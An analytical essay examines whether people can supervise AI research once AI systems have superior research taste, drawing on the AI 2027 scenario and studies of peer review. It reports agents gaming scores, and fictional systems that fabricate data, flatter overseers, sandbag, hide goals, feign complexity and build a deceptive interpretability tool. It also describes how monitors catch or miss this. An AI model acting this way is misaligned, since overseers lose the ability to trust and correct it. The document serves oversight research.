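# Can people still judge AI research once AI systems have better research taste? The claim in AI 2027 and the evidence

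## What is research taste, and what does it mean to supervise research?

Research taste is the skill of choosing problems and experiments, and of interpreting results, before anyone knows what will work. The phrase began as informal talk among researchers. Forecasters now use it too, because AI companies give their systems a growing share of the work of building the next ones, and some forecasters expect these systems to eventually have better taste than any human scientist. It is unclear whether people could still supervise the research after that.

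The best-known statement of the worry is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become better at research than the staff who oversee them. The scenario describes one possible future in detail and is not a finding. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

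### One project, step by step

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour by training on examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers to describe their work for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and their accounts fitted a repeating cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. A project published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows the whole cycle.

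In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, explains why they chose this problem. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for future systems that know more than people do, so a good method might help with scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The problem also has a clear score, which most problems of its kind lack.

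For its experiments, the team then chose two small models, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with four billion. The gap between them was wide enough to study, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the model looked at two chatbot answers and picked the one people preferred. One method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, using signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student, before any training, favors the same answer. It combines the two models' judgments into a corrected label and trains the student on the corrected labels. It then repeats the estimate and the training, using the newly trained student's judgments in place of the original student's.

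Building the experiment means writing the code for all this and finding the bugs. Running it means starting the training, watching for failures and sending the model's predictions to a server that holds the correct answers. The server sends back a number called the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" and "teacher" are the two models' scores on test questions, and the ceiling is the score the student would reach after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the result is 0.75. The label-correcting method's result was 0.78.

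Somebody still has to decide what 0.78 means. Wen and colleagues tried the method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's production training system, and gained half a point, which is within the noise. The method may exploit some quirk of the small models and the original data. Or it may be sound and the trial poor, since the trial elicited the large model's opinion crudely, by forcing a choice between A and B. The team suspected the trial, and listed richer ways of asking that they had not tried, such as letting the model reason before it answers. One of Owen's interviewees described the same difficulty. When an AI agent reports that a new design failed, someone has to work out whether the design failed or the agent botched the code. The answer determines whether the next round of the loop is another attempt, a different method or a different problem.

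In this sequence, building and running are implementation. Taste covers choosing the problem and the experiment, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next.

### Who does which part

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the steps in that project. They proposed the methods, wrote and ran the code, and analysed the results. People chose the problem, built the scoring and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. The agents given directions reached a score of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who spent a week tuning older methods.

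Several groups distinguish implementation from taste in similar ways. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, splits AI research into experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring experiments) and experiment selection (generating and ranking ideas and interpreting results). Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to automate implementation sooner because coding data is plentiful and code is easier to evaluate. Their milestones follow this split. A superhuman coder can do the best human coder's work on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all of the best human researcher's work, including the parts that require taste.

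Careers inside a laboratory follow the same progression. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far the company has automated its own work, describes new employees fixing a broken export button, more experienced ones finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior deciding what the team should build next quarter. Taste takes up little of the working day, but a bad choice at the start wastes all the engineering that follows. Owen's interviewees described planning as quick and coding and debugging as slow, but called both kinds of work vital.

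In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure experimental taste. One AI agent or human expert designs the experiments and interprets the results without touching the code, while a separate agent does all the coding. By their definition, a researcher who reaches the same score as another with half the computing time has twice the experimental taste. When trials take very few resources, running many of them may make up for some lack of taste. Anthropic suggests its agents may have done this, finding by brute force what a researcher with very good taste would have picked out early.

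The definitions do not match exactly. Jaffe and Sherburn count the choice of problem as part of taste but hold the problem fixed in their test. Anthropic's account of the weak-to-strong project uses the term more loosely, to mean a feel for which ideas might work. The definition should include interpreting results, because a researcher who picks good experiments but misreads the results will choose the next experiments badly.

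### Before and after the results

People can judge a research idea before anyone has tried it or after the results are in. Wen and colleagues made many judgements before seeing results, and some were wrong, since the agents succeeded in directions the team had expected to fail. The team also judged an idea after seeing its results, which were 0.78 on the small models and half a point on the large one.

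Research taste is hard to learn and test because of the delay between judging an idea and seeing results. One exercise in Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* is to write down a list of ideas and have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10. The ratings are a quick proxy for testing the ideas, which often takes several months. The mentor is also judging before seeing results, so the ratings can only be as good as the mentor's judgement.

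How people can judge research after the results are in depends on the kind of result. Some results can be checked against ground truth, a measure of success that does not depend on anyone's opinion, such as a test score or a machine-checked proof. The performance gap recovered is a fair example, because once the correct answers are in place, a server calculates it regardless of whether anyone finds the method elegant. Kokotajlo and Lifland contrast asking whether code passes all the test cases with asking whether research substantially contributes to the field. A computer can answer the first question, but answering the second takes either the opinion of people who know the field or a long wait.

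Even when research can be scored, the score is not enough to decide which research to do. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper on automated research into robot navigation, argues that a system cannot use the metric it is optimising to decide what to run next and what to abandon. A system guided only by that metric tends to keep refining its current best version.

Two broad kinds of AI research differ in how much ground truth is available. Capabilities research tries to make AI systems more able. For example, Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The running time and the checks show how well it did.

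Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It includes work against deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Researchers have built benchmarks for these failures, but Anthropic, in a later report on automated research, still calls measuring the success of such work enormously challenging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives two reasons for the difficulty. Detecting deception requires working out what a model believes and intends, and much safety work concerns the risks of systems that nobody has built yet. The paper's own test asks AI models to choose between research proposals, and the standard had to be the preferences of experienced safety researchers, who often disagreed.

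Some alignment research has a score, as the weak-to-strong project does, and some capabilities research may go years without one, such as a proposal for a whole new way of building AI systems. But alignment research relies on human judgement more often, so it would suffer more if that judgement failed.

### Too much to read, or too hard to judge

Supervising research involves making decisions about it as well as reading it. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI systems do. At level 4, the system does most of the task from a general request, and the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". The human therefore has to decide whether the work should continue, change direction, be accepted or be thrown out. Evaluative competence is the ability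 to make these decisions correctly and tell good research from bad, given enough time to read it.

Evaluative competence is not the same ability as taste. Wen and colleagues could see that some ideas had worked even though they would not have backed them. They could also see when an agent had cheated. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model pick it without consulting the teacher. On a coding task, where the model was supposed to predict whether a program was right, an agent ran the program against some tests and read off the answer. The team found and disqualified these entries. The main dispute over the claim in *AI 2027* is how far people can keep this competence once AI systems have better taste.

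Suppose a laboratory's AI systems produce a hundred reports, and any expert in the field could judge each one correctly in a day. One expert would need a hundred working days, about five months, while twenty experts would need a week. This is a volume problem, meaning that people could judge each piece of work but there is too much of it. Hiring more experts solves it because any of them can judge the reports. Waiting also solves it, provided new reports don't arrive faster than the experts can judge them. Anthropic expects human review to become this kind of bottleneck in its own engineering if people cannot keep up. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

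Now suppose the systems produce a single report, and no expert can tell in a year whether it is any good. This is a competence problem, meaning that people could not judge the work correctly even with ample time. Hiring more experts who cannot tell either would not solve it. Pooling their opinions would help if each had even a weak, independent sense of the answer, since many weak signals can add up to a strong one, but experts with the same training tend to share the same blind spots. If the systems already outdo the best human in the field, there is also no better expert to hire.

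Spending another year reading the report doesn't help either. Time helps if someone tries the idea and it visibly works, or if the field learns enough to follow the argument. In capabilities research, we may lose only time and money by waiting, but in alignment research, the result that settles the question could be the failure the work was supposed to prevent.

The volume problem already exists, but for AI research the competence problem is still mostly a forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its researchers could still interpret what their agents had done and why, but warned that later ideas could become much harder to verify or go wrong in ways that people struggle to catch. Anthropic calls this prospect "alien science".

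Using AI to help check a growing volume of research can leave human supervisors understanding less of what they approve. In the April 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-3, does in one. OpenBrain brings in the previous model, Agent-2, to help with the monitoring, which keeps the human workload manageable but also "exacerbates the intellectual disparity between supervisor and supervised". From outside, supervisors in this position look much like ones who still understand the work. To find out whether they do, one could give a good reader a single report and as much time as she wants, then compare her verdict with what later turns out to be true.

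## What does AI 2027 say happens to human judgement?

*AI 2027* tells a story in which OpenBrain's staff understand less of their company's research each month, and it explains some of its assumptions in boxes and footnotes. It doesn't test whether people can judge research once AI systems have better taste, and it never states as a single thesis that they can't. Readers who cite the scenario for that claim are combining passages set months apart, which give several different reasons why people fall behind.

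### January 2027: the 25th percentile

In January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering (designing and implementing experiments). Its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist, so about three-quarters of the company's scientists still have better taste. Each scientist in effect manages a team of AI systems, and the company's algorithms improve three times as fast as they would without AI.

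In the takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. A system with taste at the 25th percentile of researchers at such a company would probably choose experiments better than most people in the field.

AI 2027 offers little evidence for the percentile. In a footnote, it cites Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes scientific hypotheses, and a study in which experts rated a language model's research ideas before anyone had tried them. Critics object that the study does not support the number, and they are right. High ratings for untried ideas show that the ideas looked good to experts, and neither source ranks an AI system against an AI company's scientists. In the footnote, AI 2027 claims only that AI systems already have "some basic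 research taste", and the percentile is a guess about a system that did not exist when AI 2027 was written.

The guess also affects Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, which assumes 25th-percentile taste for the superhuman coder. If its taste is worse, reaching a superhuman AI researcher takes longer. The AI 2027 team has since become more cautious in public. In July 2025 they moved their median date for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half, while keeping 2027 as a serious possibility. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the takeoff forecast depends heavily on intuition, since there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively, and they published a new model, the AI Futures Model. These revisions concern dates and speeds and don't address what happens to the people in the story.

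### March 2027: AI systems learn to grade research

By March, Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers anyway, because the copies of Agent-3 need managers and research taste has proved hard to train, with slow feedback on research choices and less data. AI systems have some advantages in taste, such as knowing the machine-learning literature and producing ideas with little effort, but AI 2027 says their weaknesses outweigh these.

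Agent-3 gets its coding skill partly from a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain gives the current model far more time on a problem, or runs many copies in parallel, and keeps only the best answers. It trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, then repeats the process with that model. Picking the best answers requires some measure of success, so early versions of the method worked on maths and coding problems with clear answers. In March 2027, the models become good enough at verifying "more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work, for the method to work on many other tasks. From then on, AI systems grade work that no test can score. AI 2027 does not explain how the models learned to do this, or how OpenBrain confirmed that their grades were right.

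OpenBrain then has Agent-3 build exercises to train research taste. A thousand copies get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, and the more impressive their progress, the higher their score, even though impressive research isn't always right.

In the same month, people lose the ability to check AI systems by reading their reasoning, a check that requires no research taste. Earlier systems reasoned in written words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments passes on about 17 bits of information per fragment (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). Agent-3 instead feeds its internal state, several thousand numbers at a time, back into itself. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese" and estimates that it could carry over a thousand times more information. Agent-3 can think for longer this way, but researchers have to ask it to translate its thoughts or try to interpret the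 numbers with weak tools. AI 2027 adds that, to the authors' knowledge, no leading company had yet done this in its main models. If AI systems keep reasoning in English that reflects what they are really doing, bad goals would be much easier to notice and the story would be more hopeful.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

Once AI systems do the coding, the pace of AI progress depends on how soon they overtake human research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast this using four milestones. The last column of the table shows how many times faster algorithms improve with AI than without it, so 5 means that a week's work achieves what would otherwise take five weeks.

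| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Median forecast (80% interval) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence, vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

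AI 2027 predicts that AI systems will surpass the best human research taste somewhere between the superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher milestones. Its supplement describes three ways this could happen.

AI 2027 gives a 15% probability that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, or very nearly one. Its reasons are that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines, and that a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in what they know.

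AI 2027 gives a 55% probability that the coder lacks some skills because its training never taught them, in which case OpenBrain has to build new exercises. A system might have to predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or name the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months using only older data. Human engineers without AI help would need about two years for this, or about five if the exercises took much more computing power. AI 2027 acknowledges that ground truth for such tasks seems very hard to get, and that this could block the whole approach. But it argues that coding had the same difficulty, because there is no answer key for writing clean code that does what a scientist intended. The superhuman coder is assumed to have learned to do that, so the same tricks might work again.

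AI 2027 gives a 30% probability that they don't, and that the gap is a scientific problem that requires new methods. It repeats that research is harder to evaluate than code, and suggests that the difference may be "deep and large". It guesses that humans alone would need about five years.

AI help shortens all these times. Outside the 15% case, the overall median is four years of human work, but the wait is about four months in a simulation that includes the speed-up from AI.

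The supplement presents the difficulty of evaluating research taste as an obstacle for AI developers, who can't easily train a skill they can't score. The same difficulty applies to supervisors, although Kokotajlo and Lifland don't draw that conclusion. If the obstacle remains, AI systems will be slow to acquire superhuman taste, and supervisors will face the problem later. If OpenBrain overcomes it, then somebody has found a way to score research, which people might also be able to use, depending on where the score comes from. People can see a measured improvement in the next model for themselves, but if the score is another AI system's opinion, they still have to judge whether that system is right.

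AI 2027 also expects AI taste to go far beyond the human level. Its authors asked eight friends, all current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was about six times faster, or about three times faster counting taste alone. Since taste varies so much among people and doesn't seem to level off near the top, the authors guess that AI systems could eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times better than the best human. They compare themselves to a caveman on a beach wondering how deep the sea gets, and eight friends are a small sample for such an estimate.

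### April to September 2027

In April, people need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. They can still do the checking, so the problem is volume. The honesty tests that month raise a different problem.

Before its honesty training, Agent-3 sometimes fabricates data, and it uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. These incidents become rarer with training, so Agent-3 has become either more honest or better at lying. Researchers can tell which on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where they can easily distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones and train Agent-3 to give honest ones. On more philosophical questions, Agent-3 still tells people what they want to hear. If they ask about the AI race, it mentions serious theoretical concerns and adds that current methods seem to be working well, which is roughly what OpenBrain's management thinks.

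The staff also can't tell whether Agent-3 has really adopted the goals in its Spec, the document that sets out how it should behave. Its good behaviour would look the same if it had adopted them, if it were going to behave differently once circumstances changed, or if it were deliberately waiting for a chance to do so. Seeing more of the same behaviour would not settle the question. Most people in the project assume that the training worked.

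By June, most of OpenBrain's people can't usefully help, and some do harm by micromanaging. The best researchers still contribute taste and planning. But when they propose an idea, the AI systems often reply immediately with a report showing that they tested it in depth three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. The researchers' taste is less useful when they don't know what has already been tried. Even so, AI 2027 estimates that research would slow by half without human judgement.

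At about this time, OpenBrain's leaders begin to defer to Agent-3, asking it how to allocate resources and handle the government. They are sceptical at first, but become less so as it builds up a good record on short-term decisions. Its flattery makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate, so their trust is based mostly on decisions they could check.

In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, and a single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any human. This advantage in quality is separate from its advantage in quantity. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person. Together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, producing more research than any staff could read.

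AI 2027 says that people at OpenBrain can now "barely follow along", and compares their position to that of the company's board of directors. A board can approve a strategy or replace the chief executive, but it depends on what the executives report and judges them largely by results. This may be good enough for capabilities research, because the staff can watch performance go up. It is not good enough for alignment research, because a system that hides its real goals can produce the same good results as one that doesn't.

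Agent-4 hides its goals. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part aimed at honesty. Outside "a fairly narrow, checkable domain", training could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest, so it rewarded both. Agent-3 is supposed to supervise Agent-4, but it understands Agent-4's neuralese no better than people understand Agent-3's, and Agent-4 has a good sense of what looks good to its supervisor.

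### What people and weaker AI systems can still detect

People in the story do keep finding things out, apart from the honesty tests on well-defined tasks:

- Agent-2 can ask Agent-3 to run an experiment, wipe its memory and ask again in a different context. If the results differ, Agent-2 reports this to a human. The method works even when the calculations are too complex for Agent-2 to follow.
- Agent-2 can have Agent-3 evaluate the same plan twice, presenting it first as OpenBrain's and then as a competitor's, to see whether the verdict changes.
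- Weaker models read Agent-3's output, most of which no human has time to see, and would notice it obviously writing a back door into some code.
- Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do badly on purpose.
- Probes, which are detectors trained on examples of bad behaviour, show that Agent-4 is often thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either.

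A supervisor with poor research taste could use all of these methods, because none of them requires judging whether a research idea is good. They depend on OpenBrain's ability to copy the system, erase its memory, disturb it and look inside it.

In AI 2027, the alignment team's checks make it suspicious of Agent-4. Each oddity could be an ordinary AI quirk, though, and the probes also give false alarms. Agent-4 recognises staged tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. The team also builds deliberately deceptive models and finds that its methods can't reliably detect or remove the deception. These findings make a clean test result weak evidence of honesty, but they don't prove that Agent-4 is deceptive. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and their Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Even this much detection may be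 optimistic, since AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would catch such a system.

### The two endings

In October, a committee of company managers and government officials decides whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The vote is 6–4, and *AI 2027* has one ending for each result.

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. About ten alignment researchers remain, along with many copies of Agent-3. AI 2027 discusses human judgement most explicitly in a footnote here. The researchers can code up experiments quickly, but they are "bottlenecked on human judgment" because they can't trust Agent-3 to distinguish good solutions from ones that only appear good. AI 2027 adds that trusting Agent-3's research too much helped cause the trouble.

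Weaker AI systems can read most of Agent-4's research, understand some of it and flag some of the lies. When people ask for an explanation, Agent-4 pretends that the research is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing answers, because a clear explanation might help them to align it. AI 2027 adds in another footnote that some of the research, though not all of it, really is too complicated for humans. The alignment team gets the same answer either way, so it can't tell from the answer which results people really can't understand.

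The next system, Agent-5, widens the gap. People can still read all the code, but they can't understand it. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading an AI system's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case, then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. People normally come to trust an instrument by trying it on cases where they know the answer. That check fails here because the tool is wrong only when they don't know the answer.

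In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain regains some of the judgement it had lost. It locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Many copies then need new lies to support their old ones. The alignment team finds these lies with the help of weaker models and trains a lie detector on them. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise.

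The team then interrogates saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on. It isolates them and asks each the same questions about its earlier research. All of them claim that the techniques are too complicated for humans, which is the easiest story to agree on without communicating. But the questioners are experts in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and when they keep asking about details, the copies contradict one another. The team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and has been hiding the results, which are complicated but "not completely beyond human understanding". OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

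This check works because all the copies have to describe the same past work, and copies that lie without conferring will contradict each other on details. The questioners also need to know the subject well enough to ask about the right details. AI 2027 keeps the discoveries within human understanding. If they had been beyond it, the contradictions would still have exposed the lies, but nobody would have known what the research meant.

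OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, goes back to reasoning in English. The trainers don't reward its written thoughts for looking nice, since this could teach it to write nice thoughts in place of its real ones. Software paraphrases the thoughts to make it harder to hide codes in them, and on large tasks separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those in the Spec, but people can generally see what it is thinking and would soon notice if it were plotting. To produce Safer-2, which is aligned, researchers train many misaligned models, read in their thoughts how each went wrong, and change the training method until the thoughts match the Spec.

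DeepCent can't accept the delay. Hundreds of experts claim to have an alignment method that would reduce performance only slightly, and the field has no agreed way to decide which of them are right. DeepCent chooses a method that everyone present thinks will probably work, and it fails. The experts have to judge the methods before there are results, and by the time there are, the model is advising the government and has a role in the military.

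### What the authors state and what readers infer

AI 2027 says that Agent-4 is a better researcher than any human, that the staff can barely follow its work, and that some of this work is too complicated for people to understand. Readers who conclude that people can't check the research because the AI has better taste are inferring that link themselves. Other things in the scenario also prevent checking. The work comes too fast, the reasoning is unreadable, Agent-4 confuses people on purpose, and fear of DeepCent pushes OpenBrain to keep going.

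*AI 2027* says in a footnote that speeding up AI research more than about 25 times implies substantially better taste than the best humans have. Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, so beyond that point it has to choose better ones. Safer-2 roughly matches the October version of Agent-4, which had reached a speed-up of 70 times. By this measure Safer-2 has better taste than any human, and people still manage to align it because they can read its reasoning. That contradicts the simplest version of the claim, although a story is only evidence of what its writers find plausible. The example also concerns the system's goals, and nobody in the scenario has to decide whether Safer-2's research ideas are good.

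By April 2028, reading the system's reasoning is no longer enough. Safer-3 "wasn't exactly transparent", but researchers were comfortable enough with its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, to let it design its successor, Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than the top humans in every field. Safer-4's safety case seems to hold up, and the tests suggest that OpenBrain would catch a deceptive system, but AI systems wrote most of the safety case and most of the tests. As far as the reader can tell, Safer-4 is honest, but the alignment team can't rule out that it has missed something or made a mistake earlier. This is the closest the story comes to a case where people struggle to judge a system even though it isn't deceiving them. Some researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain goes ahead, so the story never shows whether more time would have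 helped.

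## How well do human experts judge research before the results are in?

In *AI 2027*, people lose the ability to judge research, and how much they lose depends on how well they could judge it before. Most of the evidence on how well people judge research comes from academic AI research, where thousands of experts score each other's papers every year. In a few studies, experts have also rated ideas that other researchers then tried out.

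### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS is one of the main conferences in machine learning. At least three reviewers score each submission from 1 to 10, and a senior researcher called an area chair uses their scores and discussion to recommend accepting or rejecting it. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence were in charge of choosing the papers. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

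The committees finished reviewing 166 papers and disagreed on 43 (25.9%). Two committees each accepting a random quarter of the papers would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common. Rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers, although the sample is so small that the true share could be under 40% or over 60%.

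The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on 882 papers without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with 35.1% expected by chance. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Decisions were no less consistent than in 2014, although annual submissions had grown more than fivefold.

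Nobody seems to have run a third experiment of this kind, but Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, offers a newer estimate. Huang used 134,912 public review scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to model how much of a score reflects the paper and how much reflects the reviewer. In simulations based on this model, two committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend between 2017 and 2025. These estimates are exploratory, and they are probably a little too low because the same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, whereas the actual rate, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%.

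Individual reviewers agree less than these percentages suggest. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Two independent reviewers ranked a pair of papers the same way 61.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### Where the committees disagreed

Some of the disagreement between committees is harmless. After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the answers, reviewers called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, they thought the other committee was right. The answers cover about half of the disputed papers, and the people who replied may have been more diligent than the rest.

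In other, more worrying cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other committee missed.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. NeurIPS gives a small number of accepted papers a talk as well as a poster. One committee would have given talks to 29 of the 882 papers and the other to 25, and they agreed on three. The other committee rejected nearly half of these top choices (26 of 54). The committees disagreed 35% less often than chance would predict on whether to accept a paper, but only 8% less often on the top choices. Part of the reason may be that organisers also choose talks for their interest to a broad audience.

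Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a score is personal opinion. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts, which measure how much each one makes the scores vary, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With leniency removed, opinion accounts for 1.27 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the remaining variance. Adding reviewers averages out some of the opinion, but each extra reviewer helps less. Agreement also doesn't show that reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references.

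### Did the scores predict which papers mattered?

Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later to see whether reviewers had picked the right papers. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' answers to a separate question, about whether the paper might have a major impact, predicted citations slightly better (0.16). The best predictor was how confident reviewers were in their own reviews (0.25), perhaps because clear papers are easier both to review and to cite.

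Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. For these papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.22. They concluded that the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. A correlation of 0.22 explains only about 5% of the variation in citations, and one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which leaves less variation in scores to correlate with citations.

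The reviewers could see the experimental results when they judged whether the paper was sound. But they couldn't yet see its influence on the field, and they predicted it poorly.

### Rating ideas that nobody has tried

A research idea gives reviewers even less information. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared people's and an AI system's ideas for research in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. All the ideas were about prompting, or finding better ways to word requests to a language model.

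"Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?" (Si et al., 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers, who wrote one each, with ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Another program rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 expert reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which were AI-generated. Across 298 reviews, the top AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but both differences could be due to chance. The comparison probably favored the AI system, since most of the researchers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers ranked their idea in only the top 43% of their own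 past ideas.

The reviewers barely agreed with each other. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, used the first half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the second half could tell these apart. The second half did so 56.1% of the time, compared with 66.0% for finished papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 papers on language models. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement about an idea (0.85) and hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

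*AI 2027* cites this study in its footnote on research taste. A forum post, *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports, Part 3*, points out that the study never tested whether the ideas worked. A follow-up study did test this, two months after the scenario came out.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (later presented at ICLR 2026), Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the earlier study. They randomly assigned the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI system, within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours building and running the experiments, and could change details such as datasets but not the method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

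| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

AI ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with 43 projects that difference is not statistically significant. The scores of AI ideas did fall significantly more than those of human ideas.

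Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One called an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" and rated it on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. Reviewers who saw the experiments noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high costs, which the first group had rarely mentioned. Some AI proposals also promised more than a small project could deliver. Six of them planned to have people rate the model's output, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Leaving these six out does not change the result.

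The AI system's method of choosing ideas may have made matters worse. Si and colleagues picked the ranking method because it was good at guessing which ICLR papers reviewers had accepted. Choosing a few proposals out of thousands this way favours those that appeal to reviewers, and some of these will look better than they are. An AI company that trained its systems on human ratings of untried ideas would run the same risk on a larger scale.

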